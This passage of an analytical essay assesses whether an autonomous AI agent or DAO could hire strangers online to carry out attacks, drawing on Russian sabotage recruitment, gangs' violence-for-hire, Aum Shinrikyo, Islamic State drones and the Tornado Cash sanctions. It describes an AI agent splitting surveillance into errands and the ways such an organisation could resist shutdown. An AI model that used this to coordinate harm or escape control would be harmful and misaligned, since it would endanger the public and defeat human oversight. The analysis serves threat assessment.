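The paper is almost certainly wrong to say that 295 of the 303 posts, or 97.4%, had been filled at least in part, a rate that would make an automated employer look remarkably successful. Only 85 posts had the status "assigned", "completed" or "partially filled". The paper's own breakdown treats the 295 as individual workers, 194 of whom were hired for nine posts. Together the 303 posts offered 12,049 places, so 295 hires would fill about 2.4% of them. A separate table in the paper gives 0.8%. Both percentages make hiring look a little less successful than it was, because a few posts inflated the number of places by seeking hundreds of people to follow a social media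 account.

The median post attracted 29 applicants, while 87 people applied to create bulk email accounts and 79 to help with passcodes. People will evidently apply for dubious work from an employer they know nothing about, at least when the work is minor fraud they can do at home.

Finishing a job and getting paid was much harder. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The employer never accepted the application, so the employer got the work for free. Of the 37 posts marked "completed", 35 recorded no hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that employers often get unpaid work this way, though one test is not enough to tell how often. A smart contract would protect workers better, but it would also lead to more false claims.

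Reporters found similar problems. Futurism found that a $40 job collecting a parcel from a San Francisco post office had 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. Becher reports that by March more than 590,000 workers were competing for about 11,300 jobs. A Wired journalist got no work even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour, and found that people were closely managing supposedly autonomous bots to promote AI startups.

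Tani told reporters that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, but she has an interest in reporting a high number. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, cites an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit as proof that AI agents were not really managing people at scale. This account is second-hand, so it is not strong evidence either.

The site is still running after the publicity around its launch. The startup investor Y Combinator now backs it, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, and on 3 December 2026 RentAHuman advertised over 787,000 profiles. Demand has grown less. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) searched RentAHuman and two competitors on 31 May and found 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Employers had cancelled 531 of them. Among the 779 that offered a real task, only 72 had a label naming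 an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 account names.

YeckehZaare mainly studied what workers had to reveal to prove that they had done a job. Almost half of the 779 listings required some action in the physical world, 37% asked for photographs and 31% for proof of identity. The evidence that satisfies an employer can also identify the worker to the police, which is a problem for the hypothetical organisation. If it asks for less proof, it pays more impostors, but if it asks for more, skilled workers have a good reason to refuse.

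In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes signing up and learning that jobs were not available in Iran. The payment page used ordinary cards and bank transfers, although Becher says the site also paid in cryptocurrency. A hostile employer on such a site would leave its messages and payment records with a company that can block users and comply with a court order. A DAO could avoid this by running its own recruitment, but it would then lack access to the 787,000 people who already have profiles on the site.

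The same lawyer describes how an agent could spy on someone by splitting the work into errands. Several strangers would each report one ordinary fact about the target's day, and only the agent would have all the facts. This is the most plausible use of unwitting workers, because an agent can combine information by itself but would need help to assemble a weapon from physical parts.

### Saboteurs hired through messaging apps

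The closest real precedent for hiring strangers to carry out attacks is Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), which updates a count by the research organisations ICCT and GLOBSEC, lists 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part. About 95% of these people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and even most of those who supported the Kremlin accepted payment. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for more serious crimes.

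Recruiters are easy to contact. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), journalists posed as recruits on the messaging app Telegram. One recruiter wanted a practice video first and promised "the money through crypto after a mission is done". RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, based on a workshop that the British think tank co-hosted in Warsaw, reports other undercover conversations in which recruiters asked only for a passport copy or basic details, did not check them, and then offered a choice of tasks. With so little vetting, recruiters will also accept reporters and police officers.

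The pay is low. RUSI reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. *Les opérations « hybrides » russes en Europe* (Gloaguen, 2026) lists a case in which people recruited on Telegram received about €100 a day to paint political slogans in Paris. ICCT reports that Russian-backed channels posing as far-right groups in Britain offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for a video of vandalism at a mosque.

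Recruits often do not get even this much. A Lithuanian court convicted an 18-year-old Ukrainian of setting fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024. He had been promised €10,000, but RUSI reports that he received a used car instead. Workshop participants said that many other saboteurs were never paid.

Russia found people to commit arson without guaranteeing payment, which suggests that distrust of the payer is not what limits recruitment for simple attacks. This weakens the argument that a DAO would succeed because it makes promises credible. A reliable contract might still attract people, perhaps more competent ones, who would refuse a doubtful promise, but the known cases provide no direct evidence of this.

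Another prosecuted case better supports the view that the threat is realistic. In October 2025 a British court sentenced five men for burning an east London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. According to ICCT, the group's leader, Dylan Earl, and his associates had approached Russian intelligence themselves. A public offer from a DAO might also attract volunteers who already wanted to attack something. But Earl's group was looking for a particular patron whose cause it supported, and a DAO that hired for any cause would have less of that appeal.

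Nobody knows what share of these operations fail. The German broadcaster DW reported an earlier version of the count, covering 110 acts up to July 2025. Perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21 (19%), but the researchers thought the true number of foiled plots was much higher because intelligence services do not disclose them all. Attacks that go ahead can also fail. In September 2024, two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment meant for Ukraine but could not set it alight.

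The arrest rate is equally uncertain. People are usually counted because investigators have identified them, so the count doesn't show how many others got away. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone responsible. Some recruits clearly escape, but nobody knows whether most do.

ICCT also found that about 90% of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person, and that friends played an important part in recruiting the youngest. This gives reason to doubt that the perpetrators were mostly isolated strangers. Even if a stranger paid them, accomplices often knew each other and could rely on each other in ways that no contract provides.

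Above all, the Russian operations had leaders. Human handlers chose the targets, wrote to recruits, invented cover stories and changed the plan when something went wrong. In one case, after a hired arsonist failed, handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. A state supplied the money, and European police could not reach handlers inside Russia. An AI agent could plausibly write the messages and send the payments, but it could not provide a state's protection or its existing contacts. It would also have difficulty checking the results. After the fires in Lithuania, the network sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage in person.

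Russia can also benefit from attacks that go badly. RUSI's participants pointed out that even a failed attempt can frighten the public, occupy the police and reveal how quickly they respond. An organisation trying to build a working attack system gains much less from a worker who botches the job.

The campaign has since moved away from casual recruits. Poland's internal security agency, ABW, reported that in 2023 Russian services relied mainly on people hired online for single jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2024 and 2025 they put more effort into "complex sabotage cells" based on organised crime, preferred former soldiers and police officers, and increased training inside Russia. This is one country's assessment but important evidence against the threat model, because the employer with the most experience of hiring strangers apparently wanted trained people and closed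 groups for its more serious work.

### Violence for sale

Criminal gangs in Europe hire strangers for shootings and murders in much the same way. Police call the practice "violence as a service", and Catherine De Bolle, a former head of the EU's police agency, called it "a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme". Recruiters look for teenagers, some only 13, on gaming sites and messaging apps, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026).

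The trade shows that some people will kill for an employer they met online, but also that they can be unreliable. In March 2025 a teenager recruited as a gunman shot a 16-year-old boy named Rio dead outside a gym in Stockholm. Detectives told Rio's mother that he was in the wrong place at the wrong time. A gang that wants to spread fear may accept such mistakes, but an employer that pays only for a particular result would find them a serious problem.

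Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* describes a joint police effort that began in April 2025. Blackburn (2026) reported in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests* that it made 193 arrests in its first six months and 280 in its first year, and had by then identified more than 1,400 people linked to the trade. These figures don't give an arrest rate, because the 1,400 include associates as well as suspects, and nobody knows how many people the police have missed.

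Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) divides the first 193 people arrested into 84 recruiters, 6 people who ordered the violence, 40 who helped, and 63 who carried out or were about to carry out attacks. In the hypothetical organisation, an AI agent would do the recruiting, so police could lose a large share of the people they now arrest. The 40 helpers and 63 attackers would be as easy to arrest as before.

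Working from abroad gives human recruiters only limited protection. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reports that police arrested five suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, France and Morocco in August and September. A software agent would have an advantage here because police couldn't arrest it. But it would still have to persuade frightened teenagers to go through with a killing, and gangs often do this with threats that might be hard for software to carry out from a distance.

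### How many people can keep a secret

The more workers a plot uses, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each worker has a probability *p* of exposing the plot before the attack, whether by confessing, boasting to a friend, getting caught or being an undercover officer. Each worker then keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If what one worker does has no effect on the others, all *n* workers keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

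| Chance that each worker exposes the plot | 5 workers | 20 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

If each of 50 workers has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, it has only about an 8% chance of staying secret. With 20 workers and a 2% risk from each, the chance is about 67%. These values are illustrative. The Russian cases can't be used to estimate *p* because they consist mostly of people whom investigators eventually identified, many of them only after the attack.

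The length of a job also affects how likely recruits are to reveal it. An arsonist who accepts a job on Monday and sets a fire on Friday has few chances to give it away, and being caught a month later does not undo the damage. Workers who design, build and test a system over many months have to keep quiet throughout. Unreliable recruits are therefore much better suited to small, quick attacks than to the large project in the threat model.

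Applicants who aren't hired could also expose the plot if an advertisement reveals something suspicious. At the RentAHuman median of 29 applicants per job, advertising 20 jobs would involve 580 people. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the police, there would be a 56% chance that nobody did. Vague advertisements reduce this risk but make it harder to find people with the right skills.

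The assumption that workers act independently is doubtful, and dropping it can raise the organisation's estimated chance of survival. If half of all such organisations were so careful that no worker ever exposed them, and each worker in the other half had a 10% chance of doing so, the average risk per worker would still be 5%. But about 50% of the organisations would survive 50 workers, compared with 8% if the risks were independent. A well-designed organisation could therefore be much more likely to survive than the average risk suggests.

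Shared records, by contrast, can make the formula too optimistic about large plots. RUSI describes three saboteurs who each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker's wallet, which allowed analysts to connect them. If every new payment gives investigators another chance to find such a link, *p* rises as the organisation grows. The formula also treats every exposure as the end of the plot, which is too pessimistic because an organisation might lose one worker and hire another.

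Keeping workers ignorant changes *p* in two ways. Someone who thinks a delivery is ordinary cannot reveal a plan they have never heard of, and won't go to the police out of guilt. But they have no reason to be discreet, so they may post photographs of the job, keep their messages, and answer a detective's questions willingly. Many of Russia's recruits did not know who was paying them, but someone who sets fire to a shop knows it is a crime and has good reason to keep quiet. The recruits' silence is therefore weak evidence of how workers who suspect nothing would behave.

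Most plots would use both deceived workers and a few who understand what they are doing, and those few could account for much of the risk. If 20 deceived workers each have a 1% chance of exposing the plot, it has an 82% chance of staying secret. Adding two informed workers, each with a 10% chance of exposing it, adds about as much risk as the other 20 and lowers the chance of secrecy to 66%.

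## Whether separately hired workers can produce a working weapon

Even if the hypothetical organisation found willing workers who all kept quiet, whatever they made would still have to work. Setting a fire for pay requires no engineering, but several strangers hired to build and program one attack system would have to do a great deal of it.

### Why a list of tasks is not enough

Engineers call making separately built parts work together integration. Suppose one workshop builds a bicycle frame and another builds the wheels. Each follows its drawing correctly, but nobody allowed for the thickness of the tyre, so it rubs against the frame. Neither workshop could have found the fault alone. Someone has to assemble the bicycle, ride it, work out what is wrong and decide which workshop should change its part.

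The opportunities for such faults grow faster than the number of parts. Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a device with 5 parts has 10 pairs and one with 20 parts has 190. In most pairs the two parts never affect each other, but somebody has to know in which pairs they do.

Finding and correcting faults also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Growing bacteria in a laboratory, for example, requires a "hands-on feel", former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

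*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) applies research on corporate learning to violent groups. The internet conveys knowledge that people can write down well, but it is poor at conveying tacit knowledge, which often passes only between people who meet. A group has to acquire information, interpret it, distribute it to the members who need it, and store it so that it isn't lost when they leave. Splitting the group into compartments makes distribution harder, but sharing information more freely can expose the network to the authorities.

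An AI manager would ease part of this problem, because it would read every worker's messages and could pass on each lesson without the workers meeting. But it would learn about a physical fault only from a worker's description or photographs, and a worker who has never seen the neighbouring part may not know what to look for. Testing also requires at least one worker to have the whole weapon, and that worker would almost certainly recognise its purpose.

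### Money, scientists and a commander

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, had much of what the hypothetical organisation would lack. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, gave the orders. The cult employed trained scientists and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

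On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult's several attempts to use biological weapons between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed nobody.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the fullest study of the programme and draws on interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, reports that the head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. The cult also released one product even though it had no effect in animal tests and a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it did not become ill. Asahara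 eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum's record suggests that separately hired strangers would struggle to produce a working weapon, because Aum had failures even though its members could meet, share buildings and try again under the same leader. Those who think the threat is realistic can fairly reply that a more level-headed manager would have noticed the failed tests. Bleek attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

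Ordinary members staffed the cult's weapons facilities, often probably without knowing what they were helping to make. This gives the threat model some support, because it shows that unwitting workers can contribute to a weapons programme. But these members worked on the cult's own premises for an inner circle that knew the plan, and about a dozen members of that circle carried out the attacks themselves.

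Aum's attack also encouraged some poor forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. None occurred in that time. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that treat an attacker's interest in a weapon as evidence that the attacker can make it.

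### A drone programme with territory

The Islamic State did much better with drones. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. By the following spring, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). Military officials believed these attacks killed more than a dozen people in total, so most evidently killed nobody. They injured many more. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten victims a day.

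Many of the drones were consumer products that the group had modified in simple ways. The manufacturers had already solved most of the integration problems, and they kept improving the drones for ordinary customers. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that violent groups often fail with a new technology at first and succeed later, partly because companies have improved it in the meantime. The hypothetical organisation could benefit in the same way, since adapting a finished product means fitting together far fewer parts than building a new one.

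However, Rassler calls the Islamic State's control of territory "a critical enabling factor", because it gave the group factories, equipment and space. He also describes how several facilities contributed to each of the group's rockets and mortars, following precise specifications from a central authority, while dedicated staff checked the quality. Separate workshops can therefore produce a working weapon if someone sets common standards and inspectors enforce them.

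The drone unit had a similar bureaucracy. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research centre at the US Military Academy, analysed 21 captured documents and found that the unit came under a Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. After each mission, operators filled in a four-page form, recording whether it had succeeded and adding any notes. Operators could learn from each other's missions through such forms. The sample is small, though, and includes only two completed forms, both from training flights.

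An AI agent could issue specifications and read thousands of forms, probably better than the committee did. It could also ask outsiders for advice, as the Islamic State asked engineers and scientists on Telegram. But the Islamic State had workshops where its members could test the advice, and territory where they could practise.

In September 2017, as the group was losing its cities, observers reported only seven sightings of its drones. The timing suggests that the programme depended on holding territory, though better defences may also have contributed. A wider count also supports this. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021) cites 440 cases in which non-state groups used armed drones, 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa. People can buy consumer drones almost anywhere, so if access to the technology were the main obstacle, attacks would probably have been spread more evenly.

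### Guns designed by volunteers

The development of 3D-printable guns is the best precedent for those who think the threat is realistic, because people with no commander solved an engineering problem together. Cody Wilson, an American gun-rights activist, led the design of the first one, an unreliable pistol released in 2013. Volunteers have since published scores of better designs.

*Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023) profiles the most influential of these volunteers, a young German named Jacob Duygu. In 2018 he complained to Wilson on Twitter that a model Wilson had published was unusable, and Wilson told him to fix it. Duygu learned to use design software, led the design of what became the world's most popular printable gun, and founded a network of designers. People have made or used the gun on five continents. Duygu died in July 2021, shortly after German police questioned him, but the network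 continued.

This is good evidence that a technical project can outlive its founder and does not need a chain of command. The project still had leaders of a kind. *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024) reports that a copyright lawsuit revealed a registered foundation with three directors behind one of the main collections of designs. Basra thinks the foundation's leadership is closely coordinated, although much of the wider movement looks like a loose network. Prominent designers, who quarrel in public about money and credit, resemble the "catalysts" of Anonymous, who had great influence but could not give orders.

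The volunteers also have advantages that a secret project would have to give up. They publish their designs, so any stranger can find a fault and suggest a correction. Many share a cause and work for free. In the United States, where making such guns is usually lawful, they can test them openly. Most importantly, although the community shares the design work, any volunteer can make and test a whole gun, so nobody has to fit together parts from anonymous suppliers.

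*Printing Terror*, an overview of cases up to June 2024, counts 35 incidents in 18 countries in which right-wing extremists made printable guns or tried to. Some involved only possession of the designs. By then, the high-profile assassinations that people had feared in 2013 had not happened. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Police said the suspect was carrying a partly printed gun when they arrested him.

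Making a gun may also be getting easier. GNET concluded from nine earlier cases that printing one still took considerable time and effort. One of the extremists in those cases got advice on his weapons from a printing forum, apparently without its moderators realising who he was. Sharp (2026) reports in the *Los Angeles Times* article *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* that San Diego police found printed guns in the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom officials describe as a would-be school shooter. The county, which is suing a supplier of printing material, alleges that anyone can now make such a gun within a day. As a plaintiff, it has reason to stress how easy this is, so the guns found in the workshop are stronger evidence than its allegation.

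A DAO could pay someone like this to carry out an attack. It would then be financing a lone gunman who uses other people's published work, and the engineering would not depend on the DAO.

### The dispute over drones

Two articles in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, argue that drones that can choose their own targets will make small groups more dangerous. In *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, Ware (2019) warned that terrorists could develop such weapons, buy them, or obtain them through leaks. He quoted the physicist Max Tegmark's scenario of a million small killer drones leaving the back of a single truck. Ware accepted that a terrorist attack with autonomous weapons was unlikely but also called the threat "imminent", and these two claims are hard to reconcile.

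In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) more modestly predicts that terrorists will carry out fairly simple attacks with AI-guided drones within the next few years. He thinks the danger lies in the ability to pick out particular victims from a distance. Terrorists may find crude systems useful before armies do, because they care less about hitting the wrong person. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he acknowledges his commercial interest.

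Sceptics reply that casualties would be limited. Small drones cannot travel far, the first explosions would warn everyone else, and most people are usually indoors or in vehicles. An attack with hundreds of thousands of drones would need an industrial supply that no terrorist group has. Simple defences would also help, and Fishman himself recommends electronic countermeasures and discreet physical barriers for likely targets.

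This reply assumes that defences will keep up with the weapons. Barriers cost money, and no government can put them around every public place. A group might also steal or buy state-made weapons instead of producing its own.

The sceptics are much more convincing about Tegmark's truck, at least if the attackers have to make the drones themselves. Nothing in the Islamic State's record suggests that a group without factories could produce weapons on that scale. But the sceptics have not answered Fishman, who does not predict mass killing. One successful assassination could have enormous political effects even if nobody else was hurt. In 2018 somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with exploding drones. The attempt failed, but it did not require many drones.

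### What capable coding agents change

The need for skilled programmers used to be a good reason to doubt that a small group could build an attack system, because they are hard to recruit for a crime and might inform on it. AI agents can now do much of the programming and quickly revise a program when a test goes badly. Fishman observes that AI is turning "non-engineers into builders", and he thinks that raising the abilities of weak teams matters as much as improving strong ones. The leading companies' checks for misuse do not cover models that people can freely download and run themselves.

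AI may also help with design. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* describes a small handgun. The activist's demonstration is weak evidence that AI could design something much more complicated, and a person still had to make the gun.

An AI agent could also coach an inexperienced worker. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe how Islamic State officials, whom they call "virtual plotters", worked online to recruit people abroad, help them choose targets, and give them technical and emotional support. Many early recruits were arrested because the officials were careless about security, but the method later became more successful. An agent could offer similar help to many people at once, and some knowledge that used to be tacit may be teachable through patient conversation.

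The physical work changes much less. Somebody has to obtain the parts, put them together and be present when they fail. Corrections also take time. If each one means sending a part between two workers and delivery takes a week, ten corrections add ten weeks and give the police ten deliveries to intercept.

An organisation could avoid these delays by hiring one capable builder and letting an agent do the programming. This is more plausible than a team of strangers who each make one part. It also makes the DAO less important, because the organisation would need little more than a way to pay that person.

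### From vandalism to mass killing

The evidence supports some kinds of attack by hired strangers much better than others.

| Harm | What the work requires | Closest precedent | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism or simple arson | One person or a few friends | Sabotage paid for by Russia | Very plausible, since human handlers already arrange it |
| Shooting one person | An attacker with a finished weapon | Killings by recruits of criminal gangs | Plausible, though recruits are unreliable |
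| One attack with an adapted consumer drone | One or two capable people who can practise | The attempt on Maduro | Plausible, with a substantial risk of failure |
| Months of drone attacks | Workshops, supplies and trained operators | The Islamic State's programme | Unlikely without territory or a state's help |
| An attack with a new weapon built by separate strangers | Shared standards, inspection and repeated testing | No known case | Very doubtful |
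| Mass killing with an unconventional weapon | Scarce skills and facilities as well as all of the above | Aum Shinrikyo | Least plausible |

The precedents are only a rough guide to what strangers could do for an organisation without a commander, because all of the attackers in them had a human leader, a human paymaster or a plan of their own. The ranking is more reliable than any estimate of how likely each attack is.

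Better AI could move the boundary between the third and fourth rows, especially if finished products need fewer changes and less practice to use. It would have less effect on the last row. Fishman points out that someone with a dangerous biological agent would still have to deal with fabrication, storage and distribution. Aum had trouble with several of these stages even though it had its own buildings and staff.

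Attackers can still kill many people with simpler means, as the Oklahoma City bombing showed, but McVeigh had only a few helpers and did not need a DAO to coordinate them.

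## Whether the organisation can be stopped once it is running

People who take the threat seriously are largely right that the organisation's code would be hard to stop, but their case is weaker for the attacks. They argue that if police arrested a hired arsonist or gunman, the organisation would hire another, because its contract would still hold the money and offer the reward, and no official could order it to close. But the contract can only move money, and it depends on other people's services for everything else.

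### What the contract depends on

| What the organisation needs | Who can refuse it | How much a refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary money for its workers | Exchanges, banks and the issuers of stablecoins | A lot, since few workers can live on cryptocurrency alone |
| A website | Hosting companies and domain registrars | It drives away casual users, but the contract keeps running |
| An oracle | The oracle's operator | The contract cannot pay until a report arrives |
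| An AI model | The company that runs the model | A lot, unless the model is free to download |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and other owners of computers | The AI agent stops until it finds another host |
| Messaging and job sites | The platforms | It closes an account, though the employer may open another |
| New entries on the blockchain | The operators who add blocks | Only a delay, unless nearly all of them refuse |
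| Donors and workers | Each person approached | No money, or no attack |

A fixed contract that offers one bounty needs the fewest of these services. An AI manager could coordinate workers best, but it needs the most services, even if it is an unstoppable autonomous agent, so it gives outsiders the most chances to interrupt the organisation.

### How Ethereum reversed a theft

The DAO, a 2016 venture fund, had no board and no office. Its investors put in 11.5 million ether (Ethereum's currency), nearly 14% of the total in existence. They were to vote on which projects to finance, and anyone who disagreed could leave with their share.

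The flaw was in the procedure for leaving, which sent out an investor's money before reducing their recorded balance. Someone who made repeated requests before the balance was updated could collect the same money many times. Programmers were discussing the weakness in public by 9 June, and by 14 June proposed repairs were waiting for the members' approval. On 17 June an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

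The DAO's own rules prevented the attacker from moving the money for 28 days. Volunteers used the time to rescue funds that were still exposed. Ethereum's developers first suggested that the network ignore the attacker's transactions, but dropped the plan after researchers found it would make the network easy to disrupt. They then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the money to a recovery contract, from which the investors could withdraw it. Most of the network adopted this version on 20 July. A minority, who thought nobody should overrule the code, kept using the old record, which survives as a separate cryptocurrency called Ethereum Classic.

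Immutability is thus partly a matter of custom. A contract's code stays the same because thousands of people run software that does not alter it, and they can agree to run different software. They did so in 2016 without a court order and without needing the attacker's keys.

They have seldom been willing to do it again. In November 2017 a user's mistake froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by Parity, and proposals to release it failed. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for another reversal, but the thieves had quickly spread the money over many accounts, and undoing their transactions would have undone those of many other people.

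A hostile DAO's treasury would be an easier target than the Bybit money in two respects, because an unclaimed reward stays in one place and fewer people would object to taking it. But most of the network would have to agree that the case was serious enough, and many would worry about which contract a government would ask them to empty next. The network might conceivably rewrite the ledger after a terrible attack, but no government could rely on that to prevent one.

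### Sanctions on a mixer with no operator

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. Many people pay equal amounts into a shared pool, and each can later withdraw to a new address by proving mathematically that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which. Smart contracts run the whole process. The mixer's founder said he had designed it "to be unstoppable", and its developers gave up the power to alter the pools.

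On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that Tornado Cash had laundered over $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. The larger figure seems to cover nearly everything that had passed through the mixer, including lawful deposits. The mixer's contracts kept running even though its website and GitHub repository disappeared and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze the USDC in the sanctioned addresses.

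Daily deposits immediately fell by about 83%, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Between 9 August and 1 October, 487 addresses still deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million. That is an average of nearly $129,000 per address, so at least some of the remaining users were moving large sums. The loss of the website and the fear of prosecution came at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

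*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) followed Tornado Cash on three blockchains from January 2020 to June 2025 and found a lasting decline in its use after sanctions, with the pools for the largest deposits emptying first. A mixer hides a payment only among other payments, so sanctions that deter lawful users also make a hostile organisation's payments easier to trace. If a pool holds 100 equal deposits, an investigator who guesses which one financed a withdrawal has a 1% chance of being right. If 83 of the other depositors stay away, the chance rises to about 6%.

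Tornado Cash survived, but as a smaller service. In *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere also found an immediate and lasting fall in transaction volume and user diversity. But net flows, meaning deposits minus withdrawals, recovered in most pools and passed their earlier level. Net flows can rise even as use falls. If a pool once had 100 deposits and 100 withdrawals a week, its net flow was zero. If it now has 17 deposits and 10 withdrawals, its net flow is higher, although far fewer people use it.

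The operators who add transactions to the blockchain could also have refused to process Tornado Cash transactions. Ethermine, the mining pool that had processed the most of them, stopped after the sanctions. Ethereum replaced mining that September, and since then block proposers have decided which blocks to add. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), a summary of New York Fed research, reports mixed evidence on whether block proposers cooperated with the sanctions. The share of blocks that did not comply grew over time.

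Block proposers can do little to stop a transaction if only some of them refuse it. If a share *q* refuse and the network picks proposers at random, the transaction waits 1/(1 − *q*) blocks on average. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, so the average wait is about two minutes if 90% refuse and twenty minutes if 99% do. To keep the transaction off the blockchain altogether, most of the network would have to reject any block that contained it, which would require agreement close to what Ethereum reached in 2016.

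### What the courts decided

Several users of Tornado Cash, supported by the exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in November 2024. Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) says the court held that the emergency-powers law behind the sanctions covers property, and that immutable smart contracts are not property if nobody holds a key that can change them. The judges reasoned that nobody can own such a contract because nobody can stop others from using it. They left it to Congress to close the gap in the law.

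The Treasury lifted its sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025. Use did not noticeably recover in the following three months that *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* covers. Some former users may have feared that the government would reimpose the sanctions. Others may have moved to newer privacy tools, in which case the sanctions reduced mixing overall by less than they reduced the use of Tornado Cash.

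The ruling protected the code but not its developers. Dutch police had arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those. American prosecutors charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, but had not caught him by the time of Storm's trial.

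None of these arrests affected the pools. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) describes a thief who waited two months and then began sending tens of millions of dollars through the mixer in November 2026. Prosecution may still deter other programmers from publishing something similar under their own names, but it would not deter the unidentifiable author that the threat model assumes.

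On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications of this kind, although Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. Tornado Cash can't fix the weakness with a software update, as an ordinary company would, so its users can only withdraw. An organisation that expected its treasury to outlast every government would depend on no such weakness being found in its own code.

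The parts of Tornado Cash that people could still change created a different risk. After the original website disappeared, some users relied on copies hosted on a peer-to-peer network. Protos' *Tornado Cash funds ‘at risk’ after hacker injects malicious code* reports that a pseudonymous contributor got harmful code into these copies through a proposal put to the project's governance vote. For two months, the code leaked information that could let the contributor steal other people's deposits. The police could try to get code into a hostile DAO's software in the same way.

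### Tracing and blacklisting

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* begins its discussion of how to counter rogue smart contracts with two methods that investigators already use against other cryptocurrency crime. They analyse the public ledger to find out who is behind an address, and they blacklist tainted money so that exchanges will not accept it. Both methods should also work against rogue contracts, according to the survey, except where payments go through mixers or other privacy tools.

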